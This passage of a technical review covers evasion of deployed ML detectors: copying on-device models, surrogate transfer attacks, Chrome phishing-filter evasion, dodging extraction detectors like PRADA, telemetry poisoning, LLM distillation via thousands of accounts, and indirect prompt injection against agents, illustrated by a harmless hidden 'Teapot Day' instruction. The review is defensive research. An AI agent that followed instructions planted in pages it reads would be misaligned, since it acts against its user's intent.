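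The simplest method therefore failed on about half of the models, but an attacker doesn't always need the model file. An automated tool called DeMistify finds the parts of an app that run its model and makes them reusable, which is enough for private trial and error. The tool succeeded on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or about 83%.

An attacker who has the model file still has a major advantage. Phone apps usually store models in a compact format that lets the app calculate answers but not gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would affect the score. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool called REOM that converted 92.6% of 244 real models back to a format with gradients. Attacks that used the gradients succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for ordinary black-box attacks.

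### Attacks that transfer from a surrogate

An attacker can also develop an attack using a surrogate model instead of the target. Many app developers adjust a public model for their own task, and attackers can often find that public model too. Huang and colleagues describe Smart App Attack, which identifies the public model behind an app and builds a similar surrogate from it. The attack fooled 38 of 53 Android apps (72%). All 53 apps used an adjusted public model, so the success rate for apps in general may be lower.

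Other researchers ran ten real apps on their own equipment, recorded each app's outputs for many inputs, and trained surrogates on this data alone. Adversarial inputs made with these surrogates fooled the original apps 66.6% of the time on average. One group attacked iPhone apps by using the Android versions of the same apps as surrogates.

A simple case shows why attacks transfer. Suppose the surrogate and the target each multiply the numbers in an input by a set of weights and add up the results. Scale both sets of weights to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. If the attacker moves the input a distance d in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest, then

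- the surrogate's score falls by d
- the target's score falls by d × cos θ.

If the target's score starts 2 points above its threshold, the attacker has to move the input by 2 / cos θ, which is about 2.2 when cos θ is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.1. A surrogate with the same starting point as the target is likely to have similar weights, so a small change may be enough. Neural networks are more complicated, but the example also explains why attackers often make a larger change than the surrogate requires.

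These success rates also roughly indicate how much evidence the vendor would receive. If each finished input has a 66.6% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1.5 attempts on average, and the first three all fail less than 4% of the time. Even the fastest attack in AdvQDet's tests needed an average of 17 queries. The attempts probably aren't fully independent, since attacks prepared on a surrogate work better against some apps than others, but a detector that relies on a run of similar queries would usually have almost nothing to compare.

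### The case of Chrome's phishing filter

Google's Chrome browser checks pages for phishing with a model that runs on the user's own computer. Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, studied this model when Chrome had more than a billion users. It had 2,130 rules, nearly all of which combined one to four features of a page, such as a phrase in its text or a part of its address. Each rule had a weight, and the model added up the contributions of all the rules to get a total L. It then calculated the decision score

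s = e^L / (1 + e^L)

and treated the page as possible phishing if s was at least 0.5, which is the same as L being at least 0.

Google had disguised the features with a cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to calculate from a phrase but hard to reverse. Liang and colleagues recovered 815 of the 1,009 features in about a dozen hours. That gave them the full content of 1,807 rules, or 84.8%, and part of another 196, leaving 127 secret.

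They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all 100 got past the latest version of Chrome. This worked whether they added features typical of legitimate pages or removed suspicious ones. One page that imitated a bank's login screen scored 0.9986 (L = 6.6). Adding six phrases lowered the score to 0.2784 (L = −0.95), an average drop in L of about 1.25 per phrase. Removing four suspicious phrases instead lowered the score to 0.4591.

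Chrome sent a page's address to Google's servers for closer analysis only if the model on the device had given the page a score of 0.5 or more. An attacker who evaded that model therefore also avoided the analysis on the servers.

Liang and colleagues don't report a response from Google. By 2023, Chrome had a second model that classified a reduced screenshot of each page. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that the 2016 evasion method still worked against the older model, so they focused on the new one. They copied it from the browser's memory and altered 135 real phishing pages that it had detected. All 135 then evaded detection. Each altered screenshot took an average of 10.7 minutes to prepare on an ordinary processor.

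The new model probably did help against phishers who weren't trying to evade it, because only 20 of the 135 pages also needed changes to get past the older model. But the changes were hard to notice. In a test, 23 computer science students correctly identified 34% of the altered pages and wrongly reported changes in 33% of the originals. The task was harder because they had to point to a changed area to get credit for an altered page, but they still couldn't be relied on to catch pages that got past the model.

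The Cylance bypass of July 2019 also began with researchers analysing a security product's code. Their method only added game text to malware, so Microsoft's monotonic classifiers would block it. Those classifiers would not stop attackers who remove suspicious features, a method that worked on every page in the Chrome study.

Both cases involved researchers rather than criminals, so we can't infer from them how often real attackers prepare attacks this way. But they show that popularity doesn't protect a vendor, since one copy of Chrome's model was enough to prepare attacks against every user who had the same version.

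### Detecting extraction from the distances between queries

When a model runs only on a server, an attacker normally has to send it many queries to build a good surrogate. PRADA, one of the defences that Rashid and Such adapted for their malware tests, tries to detect this. As *D-ADD* (2025) explains, it uses a standard statistical test, the Shapiro–Wilk test, to measure how closely the distances between consecutive queries from an account follow a bell curve:

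W = (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)² / ((x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the distances in order from smallest to largest, and m is their average. The constants a₁ to aₙ come from a statistical table and depend only on the number of distances. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve, and the detector raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold.

For five distances, the constants are approximately −0.665, −0.241, 0, 0.241 and 0.665. The two sets of distances below are invented.

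| Distances | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.99 |
| 1, 1, 1, 8, 8 | 40.2 | 58.8 | 0.68 |

With a threshold of 0.9, PRADA would flag the account in the bottom row. A real system would use many more than five distances, but the pattern in that row is typical of some extraction attacks. These attacks start with a few genuine images, which are far apart, and then add artificial variations that lie close to one another. *D-ADD* reports that PRADA works well against these attacks.

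PRADA works much less well against attackers who choose their queries differently. *D-ADD* lists several extraction attacks that PRADA isn't suited to detect, including KnockoffNets, which queries a model with ordinary images from another collection. *ES Attack* (2020) describes a method that generates its own images instead of using real ones. PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 images generated this way for an attack on a model that recognizes handwritten digits. *ES Attack* also describes PRADA as too slow for companies that host models.

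An attacker can also disguise an attack that PRADA would normally catch. *PRADA* (2018), the paper that introduced the detector, acknowledges that some attackers could evade it by changing the distances between their queries, although this might make the surrogate less accurate. Others could add dummy queries that teach them nothing but make the distances look normal. Depending on the model and the attack, this required three to ten times as many dummy queries as useful ones. In one case, an attacker with 6,680 useful queries needed 41,160 dummies. The paper describes its estimates as a lower bound.

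That increase is useful if the host charges for each query or limits how many an account can send. It would matter much less to an attacker with many accounts, each sending too few queries for the test to work.

A host can instead try to make each answer less informative. In the *ES Attack* tests, rounding the returned probabilities reduced the accuracy of a stolen model that classified small photographs only from 80.8% to 80.3%, while returning just the highest probabilities reduced it to 69.6%. For handwritten digits, the stolen model became more accurate with either defence. Small random changes to the probabilities aren't much better. *D-ADD* points out that if these changes leave the most likely label the same, an attacker can ignore the probabilities and learn from the labels.

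PRADA can't help once an attacker has copied the model file. The vendor doesn't see queries sent to the copy, so it has no distances to test. Installing the same detector on the device wouldn't help either, because the attacker would control the device.

### What it costs to protect a model on a device

Since a vendor can't monitor a private copy, many researchers try to prevent copying. Encryption protects a model in storage, but the app has to decrypt it before using it, and several tools can then copy it from memory. Other defences disguise the model, tie it to a particular app or run it in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the device can't inspect. Huang and colleagues give these measurements:

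| Defence | How it works | Measured benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Disguises the model's structure and parameters | Structural similarity to the original falls to 0.67 | About 20% more memory and an app 3.2 to 59.8 MB larger |
| DynaMO | Spreads correct values across paired operations | Extraction of weights falls from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
| NNSplitter | Keeps 0.002% of the weights in trusted hardware | Accuracy of a stolen model falls to 10% | Needs trusted hardware to store and restore the weights |
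| MMGuard | Ties the model to its app and checks for changes | Stolen or altered models stop working properly | Startup takes 50–69% longer, or 449 milliseconds on average |
| TZ-LLM | Runs a whole language model in trusted hardware | Protects the model even if an attacker controls the operating system | The first word takes 5.2–28.3% longer, and later words 1.3–4.9% longer |

Most of this overhead seems acceptable for an app that needs the protection. Compatibility may be the larger problem. MMGuard worked on 37 of the 43 apps tested and failed mainly on models or operations it didn't support. Huang and colleagues say phone makers and software developers still lack a widely adopted system for running models in trusted hardware.

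An attacker may also be able to reconstruct what a disguise hides by watching the app run, because the app must still compute the right answers. Systems that only partly rely on trusted hardware have a similar problem. Some leave most of a language model's weights outside the protected area, in disguised form, to use the device's faster chips. Researchers recovered private weights from such systems by comparing the disguised weights with public models. A stronger disguise called ArrowCloak increased running time by 46% compared with leaving the weights undisguised.

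Even if a defence stopped anyone from ever reading the weights, an attacker could still install the app, give it inputs and record its answers, because the app has to answer its user. Those answers are enough to train a surrogate like those used to fool ten apps 66.6% of the time. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also conclude that strong protection can't prevent this kind of copying. Hiding the weights is still worthwhile because it denies attackers the gradients that made attacks so effective in the REOM tests, but it doesn't let the vendor see the attacker's experiments.

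MMGuard, a tamper check, can stop an app from running a modified model. Tamper checks don't detect an input that an attacker crafts on one phone and sends to another, because the attack doesn't require any change to the victim's model.

Watermarks are deliberate changes to a model that let its owner recognise a stolen copy, so they also act too late to prevent the theft. A tool called THEMIS added watermarks to models in 327 of 403 apps, but reduced their accuracy by up to 12.76% when it lacked labelled data. A watermark may help a developer prove that a competitor is selling a stolen model, but a malware author has no reason to publish a surrogate.

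### Updating and varying the model

If attackers can copy the model, the vendor can try to make each copy useful for a shorter time. Miao and colleagues retrained Chrome's image model on 50 of their adversarial pages, and the new version detected all 85 of the others. Those 85 pages came from the same attack as the training pages and targeted the old model, so the result only tests whether retraining stops existing attacks. Miao and colleagues didn't report a false positive rate for the retrained model or try new attacks on it. They also tested a simpler defense, filtering the screenshots to remove small irregularities, but it detected only 92 of the 135 pages.

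A phisher could copy the new version and start over. At 10.7 minutes a page, preparing all 135 screenshots again would take about 24 hours on one computer. Frequent updates would slow down an attacker with many pages, but one who needs only a single page would lose about 11 minutes. The vendor would also have to test every update for false alarms before shipping it.

A vendor can also ship different models to different devices. Suppose it divides its customers equally among ten models, and an attacker uses a copy of one model to prepare a file that fools it. If the file had a 66.6% chance of fooling each of the other nine, it would evade detection on about 70% of devices on average. This would be only a modest improvement in protection, but the remaining 30% of devices would flag the file. If the vendor received their reports, it would know that some of its models had classified the file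 as malicious and others as clean, and could examine it before the attack spread further.

The attacker could respond by obtaining several of the models and crafting a file that fools them all. Liang and colleagues make a similar point about using several classifiers together on one device, which gives the attacker more work but doesn't fix the basic problem, since the attacker can study every classifier. With ten models, the vendor would also have to maintain ten sets of thresholds and false positive rates. Variation between models is therefore probably more useful for producing disagreements that a backend can detect than for blocking attacks.

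### A second model in the cloud

A vendor can keep a stronger model on its servers, where attackers can't copy it directly, and let that model make the final decision. This can fail if the device sends only suspicious cases to the server, as in Chrome's 2016 design. An attacker who gets the device's model to classify a page as safe then also prevents the server's model from checking it.

Lowering the reporting threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would help a little. Chrome would then have reported both altered versions of the bank page, which scored 0.2784 and 0.4591. But an attacker who knew about the change could add one more phrase. If it had the average effect of the first six, it would lower the score from 0.2784 to about 0.10. The lower threshold would also make Chrome send Google the addresses of more harmless pages.

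Random checks are harder to evade because they don't depend on the score. Suppose each device sends one in every 1,000 low-scoring pages to the server. If 5,000 people visit a phishing page, the server has a 99.3% chance of receiving it at least once. If only 50 people visit, the chance is 4.9%. Random checks are therefore a good way to find large campaigns but would miss most attacks on a single company. They also reveal some of the user's harmless activity to the vendor.

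The server could examine every input instead, as in Kaspersky's Android scanner. Copying the model on the device would then no longer be enough for an attacker, but the vendor would lose most of the speed, privacy and offline protection of a local model. A reasonable compromise for malware would be to require the server's approval only for actions that can do serious harm, such as running a new program with administrator rights. An attack might still transfer from a surrogate to the server's model, but the vendor would have a record of it.

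### When attackers reveal their drafts

Attackers sometimes give up the secrecy that a local copy offers. In 2016, if a phisher put a draft page on the public web and opened it in an ordinary copy of Chrome, the browser would have sent the page's address to Google whenever its model scored the draft 0.5 or more. Chrome would not have reported drafts that scored lower, so Google's record would have contained the attacker's failures and stopped when a draft succeeded.

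Miao and colleagues kept their test pages on a local server so that the pages wouldn't leak. Chrome normally doesn't run its phishing models on local pages, so they changed the browser's source code to make it check them. A phisher could do the same and test any number of drafts without contacting Google.

Malware authors face a harder choice because they often want to evade many companies' scanners at once. A public scanning service is convenient for testing drafts because it runs each file through dozens of products and reports which ones flag it. But these services commonly share the files they receive with security vendors. If an author uploads 20 drafts in a week, vendors may have all 20 before any of them reaches a victim.

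A vendor could search those uploads for a series of closely related files that fewer and fewer scanners flag. The falling count would matter more than the similarity, since honest developers also upload successive builds. But a developer fixing a false alarm would produce a falling count too, so an analyst would still have to check what the program does. An attacker can avoid this kind of search by buying the scanners and testing drafts on a disconnected machine, although products that depend on a cloud model may not return complete results there.

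## Linking evidence across many devices

An attacker who prepares a file on a disconnected machine still has to send it to someone. If the victims all run one vendor's product, their devices report to the same backend, where the vendor can compare events that look unremarkable on any single device. This works if the parts of a campaign share something that ordinary files don't, and if the reports come from real devices and haven't been falsified.

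### Fifty devices that each receive one odd file

Suppose a vendor protects a million laptops and counts a file as odd if the vendor has never recorded it before and its decision score is uncertain. Each laptop receives an odd file about once every 100 days, so the fleet reports about 10,000 a day. One morning an attacker sends a different variant of a malicious program to each of 50 laptops in one region.

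An odd file on any one of the 50 laptops doesn't justify an alarm, because about 10,000 other laptops also receive one that day. Counting odd files across the fleet doesn't help, because the daily total normally varies by about 100, so 50 more wouldn't stand out. The vendor has to count files that share particular features. In this example, all 50 variants arrive within six hours, on laptops in a region that has one in 20 of the fleet, and contain a code fragment that occurs in 1% of ordinary odd files.

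| Files counted | Ordinary number | Typical variation | Size of 50 extra files, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd files that day | 10,000 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Odd files from the region | 500 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Odd files from the region with the fragment | 5 | 2.2 | 22 |
| The same, within the six hours | 1.25 | 1.1 | 45 |

These figures assume that ordinary odd files arrive independently and evenly through the day. The vendor also doesn't know in advance which region or fragment matters, so it has to check many combinations. If it checked eight million groups like the one in the bottom row each day, about seven would have ten or more files by chance, but a group with 50 would practically never occur.

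Harmless events other than coincidence can also produce the same counts. For example, a small software company might send a new program to 50 local customers on the same morning, with a slightly different build for each.

### Signals that link the parts

Microsoft's models already use many features that could link events. Parikh and colleagues list the file's signer (the publisher identified by its digital certificate), the address the file came from, the program that started it, and the device's operating system and location.

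| What the events share | Why a campaign might produce it | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Code fragments | The attacker makes variants of one program | Developers use the same library |
| Signing certificate | The attacker has only a few certificates | One company signs all its products |
| First-seen time | The attacker sends the files in one batch | A software release |
| Location | The attacker chose targets in one area | A tax program for one country |
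| Device age, meaning how long the vendor has known the device | The attacker has just set up fake devices | A company buys new laptops |
| No model can classify them | The data are false or incomplete | A new file format or a faulty update |

A vendor may have only hours to link reports from different devices. Parikh and colleagues describe a small attack in central and western Canada that reached most of its targets within five and a half hours. A backend that compared reports once a day could easily have missed the pattern until most of the files had arrived.

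### Fake traffic for a certificate

Attackers can also try to manipulate the signals that a vendor relies on. Vendors may trust a program more if many machines have already run software signed with the same certificate without trouble. Parikh and colleagues describe a campaign in which attackers generated synthetic traffic to give a certificate that kind of history quickly. The campaign took place in early 2017, according to an outline of the Black Hat talk. Malware signed with the certificate would presumably then have looked more trustworthy.

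The first sign was a high percentage of traffic that the models had not classified. The campaign targeted Windows 8, and the slides plot the classified share separately for Windows 7, 8 and 10. Separate plots can show a drop that is hard to see in the combined figure. Suppose Windows 8 supplied 5% of all traffic and its classified share fell from 95% to 50%, while the other versions stayed at 95%. The combined share would fall only to 92.75%, which is much easier to mistake for normal daily variation.

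While investigating the conspicuous traffic, the team also found low-volume attacks and attacks that used unsigned files. These attacks might not have raised an alarm by themselves.

The attackers had guessed the main features the existing models used, which were time, traffic and the digital certificate. The team responded with complementary models that used additional features. These filtered the fake traffic out of the telemetry, and the combined models kept it out of the training data. Otherwise the next version of the classifier might have learned from the attackers' reports that the certificate was safe.

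Parikh and colleagues understandably don't name the additional features, but they also don't report how much genuine traffic the filter removed. The case is still good evidence that attackers falsify telemetry and that a vendor can notice it. However, the first warning depended on the fake traffic being hard to classify. Attackers who had copied ordinary traffic more closely might not have changed the share of traffic that could be classified.

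### Testing the combined model with corrupted inputs

A vendor that uses several different models is less exposed when an attacker corrupts one of them. Microsoft, for example, uses a stacked ensemble, in which several base models feed a final model. The base models differ in their features, training methods, training data and settings. One uses just over 500 features, and another uses more than 16 million.

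The final ensemble can find malware that none of the base models is sure about. For one malicious script, the slides list a score of 0.91 from this ensemble and four other scores between 0.06 and 0.64. The ensemble accounted for 12% of the threats that the cloud service blocked.

Parikh and colleagues tested how well the ensemble copes with bad inputs. In one test, they added classifiers that gave random answers and trained the final model with them:

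| Random classifiers added | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.18% | 0.875% |
| 2 | 96.12% | 0.883% |
| 4 | 96.04% | 0.891% |
| 6 | 95.89% | 0.894% |
| 8 | 95.85% | 0.897% |
| 10 | 95.85% | 0.913% |

With ten random classifiers, the ensemble missed about 336 more of every 100,000 malicious files and wrongly flagged about 39 more of every 100,000 clean ones. Parikh and colleagues call this drop in performance negligible. But random answers are a fairly easy test, because the final model can learn during training to ignore them. An attacker would prefer to corrupt a base model that was accurate during training, since the final model would have learned to rely on it.

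Another test comes closer to this. The team altered the output of one base classifier for a growing share of files and concluded that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the ensemble was robust to the loss of one classifier. In a further test, they flipped the values of the ensemble's two most important features. The slides chart the results of both tests but give no figures.

A false positive rate of 1% is also 10,000 times the one-in-a-million rate that the same slides give for a single model. The tests suggest that variety among models limits the damage from one corrupted source, but they don't show how much protection remains at the lower false positive rates a commercial scanner needs. They also don't cover an attacker whose false reports reach several models at once, which could happen if the models train on the same telemetry.

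### Reading attacks from clusters of devices

The network company Cisco holds a patent on protecting a different kind of model, one that identifies the type of each device on a network. *Protecting device classification systems from adversarial endpoints* (Vasseur, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that groups devices with similar traffic into clusters. An expert labels a cluster, for example as a type of thermostat, and the service writes a rule that gives the same label to new devices that match. The network then applies the policy for that type, such as keeping a hospital's MRI scanner off the internet.

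The patent describes two kinds of attack on this service. In a flood, a few devices change their apparent identities very quickly, so the service creates many new clusters and sends them all to experts for labeling. In database contamination, fake devices slowly corrupt the clusters and the rules based on them. An attacker can use a flood to hide the contamination.

To detect a flood, the service tracks how many unknown devices appear and where. It gives each new device a trust index, which is low if the device appeared as part of a sudden burst, especially at one location. It can also lower the index when a device's attributes don't fit its surroundings, for example if a device in an office has a network address from a maker of industrial sensors.

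Detecting contamination requires comparisons over a longer period. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 cameras whose data packets average 100 bytes, and an attacker adds five fake cameras a day whose packets average 120 bytes. The cluster's average rises by 0.1 bytes on the first day and by a total of 4 bytes after 50 days. A monitor that compares each day with the day before might never raise an alarm, while one with a 50-day-old baseline would measure the whole change. Vasseur and colleagues also recommend checking where the change came from. If a stable cluster starts to grow and most of the growth comes from one location, they consider this a clear sign of contamination.

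When the service detects a possible attack, it can stop retraining the cluster's rule until an expert reviews the changes. It can also store data from untrusted devices separately or discard it. The service groups similar devices into one alert to avoid overwhelming the reviewers. A version that serves several organisations can block the same devices on all their networks.

This design deals well with the difference between a burst and a slow change, but the patent contains no test results. Bursts also have ordinary causes, such as a factory installing 500 sensors in a weekend. Vasseur and colleagues expect that fake devices will rarely behave consistently with the identities they claim. That is probably true of crude fakes, but less so if the attacker studies a real camera first. Sharing blocks between networks is also risky, because a rule based on the fake cameras' attributes could disconnect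 real cameras at every customer if the fakes resemble them closely enough.

### False reports, fake devices and silence

Evidence from a fleet is much weaker if the attacker can register fake devices cheaply. Suppose a vendor starts to trust a certificate after 10,000 devices have run programs signed with it for a month without trouble. If each fake device costs one cent to register, the attacker can get a certificate trusted for $100. The vendor could count only devices that it has known for a year, but a patient attacker could register fake devices a year ahead.

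A stronger requirement is a secret key that the manufacturer builds into a chip in each device, which lets the vendor check that a report comes from a real machine. If each machine costs $200, an attacker would have to spend $2 million on 10,000 machines to get the same reputation, unless they already control other people's machines. The key doesn't guarantee that the report is true, because malware on a real laptop may be able to feed false data to the reporting software.

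Fake devices can add false reports but can't delete true ones, so whether they can hide an attack depends on how the vendor counts reports. Suppose 50 real devices run a program and all 50 report damage. If a million fake devices then report that the program is harmless, the share of devices reporting damage falls from 100% to about 0.005%, but the number stays at 50. An alarm based on the number would still work, although an attacker could set it off with 50 false reports of damage from a competitor's program.

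False telemetry does more lasting damage when the vendor trains on it. Parikh and colleagues recommend checking incoming telemetry for anomalies before training, and keeping the proportions of clean and malicious examples fixed. Fixed proportions stop a flood of fake clean reports from making malware seem rarer, but they don't remove the fakes. If half of the reports labelled clean are fake, about half of the clean examples chosen at random will be too.

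A strict filter that removes unusual reports may also remove the examples most useful for training the model, because new malware looks unusual. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that an antivirus model hardened against deceptive data becomes worse at detecting new malware, and that developers have to keep balancing the risk of being deceived against the risk of missing new malware.

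An attacker with real victims can avoid bursts by working slowly. If the attacker in the 50-laptop example sends one file a day for 50 days, the region's normal count of odd files containing the fragment over that period would be 250, with a typical variation of about 16. The 50 extra files would then be only 3.2 standard deviations above normal, instead of 22. The vendor could still investigate, but it would have to keep the data for seven weeks and accept many more false leads. Working slowly also carries a risk for the attacker, because a defender who finds the first file has seven weeks to protect the remaining targets.

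Malware may also stop a device from reporting. If 3% of a million laptops don't report on a normal day because they are switched off or disconnected, another 50 won't stand out among those 30,000. A better test is whether the silence follows a particular event. If 40 of the 50 laptops with the odd file stop reporting within an hour, when one or two would be normal, their silence links them. This works only if each device reports the file before the file runs.

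### Thousands of accounts with a few requests each

Companies that host large language models face a similar problem with accounts instead of devices. A competitor can train its own model on the hosted model's answers, a form of extraction these companies call a distillation attack. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its Claude models this way, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

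In an example from Anthropic, a prompt asking for careful data analysis would be unremarkable from one customer, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, the operators moved nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours. Such a simultaneous change can help link accounts, although ordinary customers also switch when a new model appears.

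OpenAI reported a more thinly spread campaign in July 2026. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users over two days. Further investigation of related prompt patterns led to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

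In a third case, Moonshot allegedly passed its customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if its own model had written them. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that 5,380 accounts relayed nearly 300,000 requests in ten days.

| Activity | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
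| Three developers, reported by Anthropic in February 2026 | About 24,000 | More than 16 million | About 670 |
| Relayed customer requests, over ten days | 5,380 | Nearly 300,000 | About 56 |
| OpenAI's two-day peak in July 2026 | About 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

The relayed requests are especially hard to recognise from their content because real people wrote them for ordinary reasons, so a provider has to depend more on links between the accounts. In Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, mentions accounts that send thousands of requests instead of dozens and many new accounts at the same time as warning signs. The first sign would not have applied to the average account in OpenAI's case.

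Attackers can obtain many identities. Klein says some organisations create tens or even hundreds of thousands of accounts, and Anthropic found a single reselling network that managed more than 20,000 at once and replaced those it lost. The network also mixed extraction requests with requests from unrelated customers. OpenAI's enforcement covered thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Klein thinks the problem is very hard to stop completely but worth slowing down.

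These reports come mostly from the companies that were attacked, and outsiders can't easily check them. Anthropic doesn't say how many honest customers its detection tools flagged. OpenAI attributed a core part of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson notes that it cited no technical evidence. OpenAI was also unsure whether all the activity was related. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The figures are stronger evidence that providers can find linked accounts than they are of who controlled those accounts or how many the providers missed.

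### One memory per account or one for everyone

The July figures are a serious problem for any detector that stores each account's queries separately. The 2019 image detector needs 50 stored queries per account, so an average of four would give it too few queries to run. A detector with a global memory, like Blacklight, could compare all 16,000 requests across accounts.

But a global memory also collects similar requests from honest users. If a popular app adds the same instructions to every question before sending it to a language model, thousands of its customers may produce nearly identical prompts.

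As a middle course, a provider could group accounts that share a payment method, sign-up time or network, and keep one memory per group. A thousand linked accounts with four requests each would supply 4,000 requests to compare, while unrelated users of the popular app would mostly stay in separate groups. The grouping might still combine unrelated people who use the same university network, or miss links between an attacker's accounts if each is paid for with a different stolen card. The provider could reasonably require several links before treating accounts as one user.

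Even a global memory covers only one provider. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the campaigns' operators deliberately spread their activity across providers and platforms. Some requests also pass through intermediaries that hide information about the user. The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries compare their records, and suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. Antivirus vendors could benefit from similar comparisons, since one malware campaign may reach customers of several vendors. However, each exchange of records gives more organisations access to users' data.

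### What central collection costs in privacy

Data that link a campaign across devices can also identify people. A record of which programs a laptop ran, where and when, may reveal its owner's employer, illness or movements. Services that host models can collect even more sensitive material. The Free Press Journal reports that the requests relayed to Claude included working login details for a Russian government database. The people who typed such requests didn't know their requests would reach Anthropic's servers.

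The simplest protection is to collect less detail. In the example with 50 laptops, if the vendor knows the region and the six-hour period, the 50 extra files raise the count 45 standard deviations above the expected number. If devices report only the date, the figure falls to 22. If they also omit the region, the vendor expects 100 files with the fragment across the fleet, and the figure falls to 5. That is still worth investigating, but a vendor that checks hundreds of thousands of fragments would occasionally get a false lead of that size.

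Devices can also hide their individual answers. Suppose the vendor asks a million laptops whether they have received a particular file. In one method, each laptop tells the truth with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer otherwise, so no single answer proves whether that laptop received the file. If none has received it, the vendor expects 250,000 positive answers. If 50 have, it expects 250,025, but chance alone typically shifts the total by about 433. The method protects people well and can measure common events, but it would hide a small campaign.

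Secure aggregation keeps the total exact. Each device adds a secret random number to its answer, and the devices choose these numbers so that they cancel out in the sum. If one laptop adds 37, for example, another subtracts 37. The vendor learns that 50 laptops have the file but not which ones. But the vendor has to know which file to ask about, and a new campaign usually uses files that nobody has listed yet.

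Threshold reporting deals with that problem by encrypting each file's fingerprint so that the vendor can read it only after, say, 20 devices have reported the same one. The vendor can then read the fingerprint of a file sent to 50 laptops, but not that of a private document on one laptop. If every laptop receives a different variant, the devices have to report fingerprints of fragments instead of whole files. A dishonest operator could add 19 fake devices to uncover the fingerprint of a file that only one person has.

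In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the vendor only the changes to the model's parameters. The vendor averages these changes, so it can learn a pattern common to many devices without collecting their files. In a fleet of a million, though, 50 devices contribute only 0.005% of a simple average. The changes may also reveal something about the training data.

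Private methods also make it harder to catch false reports. If the vendor can't read individual contributions, it can't easily notice that 10,000 of them come from devices set up yesterday, or that one device answered 1,000 to a yes-or-no question. Cryptographic checks can ensure that every answer is 0 or 1, but not that it is true. A vendor that collects less about each device therefore has more reason to verify that the device is real.

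## Campaigns against language models and agents on devices

A malware scanner that an attacker fools mislabels a file, whereas a fooled agent may use its tools (functions that let it act in other programs) to send an email, delete a folder or pay a bill. This difference changes how a campaign reaches its targets and where a monitor can find evidence of it.

### How a web page can instruct an agent

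A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. If a user asks an agent to summarise a page that contains an instruction addressed to AI systems, the model may follow it as if the user had written it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that the attack may work without any input from the user. For example, an assistant that automatically sorts new mail reads whatever arrives.

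Malware authors have to deliver a file to each victim, but here the victims' own agents fetch the attacker's text, so the attacker never has to touch the device. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, pointed out in March 2026 that a single page can influence many users' agents. The damage depends on what each agent is allowed to do. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint calls a browser assistant that can only summarise "low-risk".

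Monitors based on decision scores are hard to apply to agents. An agent doesn't compare one number with a threshold, so the vendor has no score curves for clean and malicious inputs. A tool call also has no fixed correct label, since sending the same email could be what one user wanted and data theft from another. Defenders therefore look at the incoming text, whether the agent's actions match the user's request, the order of the tool calls, and whether the same text appears on many devices.

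An invented, harmless example shows how these signals differ. A woman asks the assistant on her laptop to compare kettle prices at three online shops and save the result as a note. One shop's page contains an instruction, invisible to people, for AI assistants to add "Teapot Day" to the calendar. Her assistant opens the three pages, adds the calendar entry and saves the note. That week, 200 laptops in the vendor's fleet open the page with the instruction, and 12 of their assistants add the entry.

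### Classifiers over incoming text

The most direct defence is a classifier that scores each text before the agent reads it. Most of these classifiers are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known injections.

In the example, the shop page might score 0.4 when the threshold for blocking is 0.9, because the hidden sentence is polite and asks for something ordinary. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would block the page, but it might also block every concert hall page that invites visitors to add a date to their calendars.

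False alarms are already a serious problem for some of these classifiers. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested them on harmless tool outputs, the text that an agent receives after using a tool. Many of the outputs came from AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle tasks such as mail and travel bookings. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard flagged 29.5% and would have stopped 59.8%.

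So many tasks stop because an agent reads several outputs per task and one false alarm is enough. If each output has a probability p of causing a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, a task with k outputs has at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

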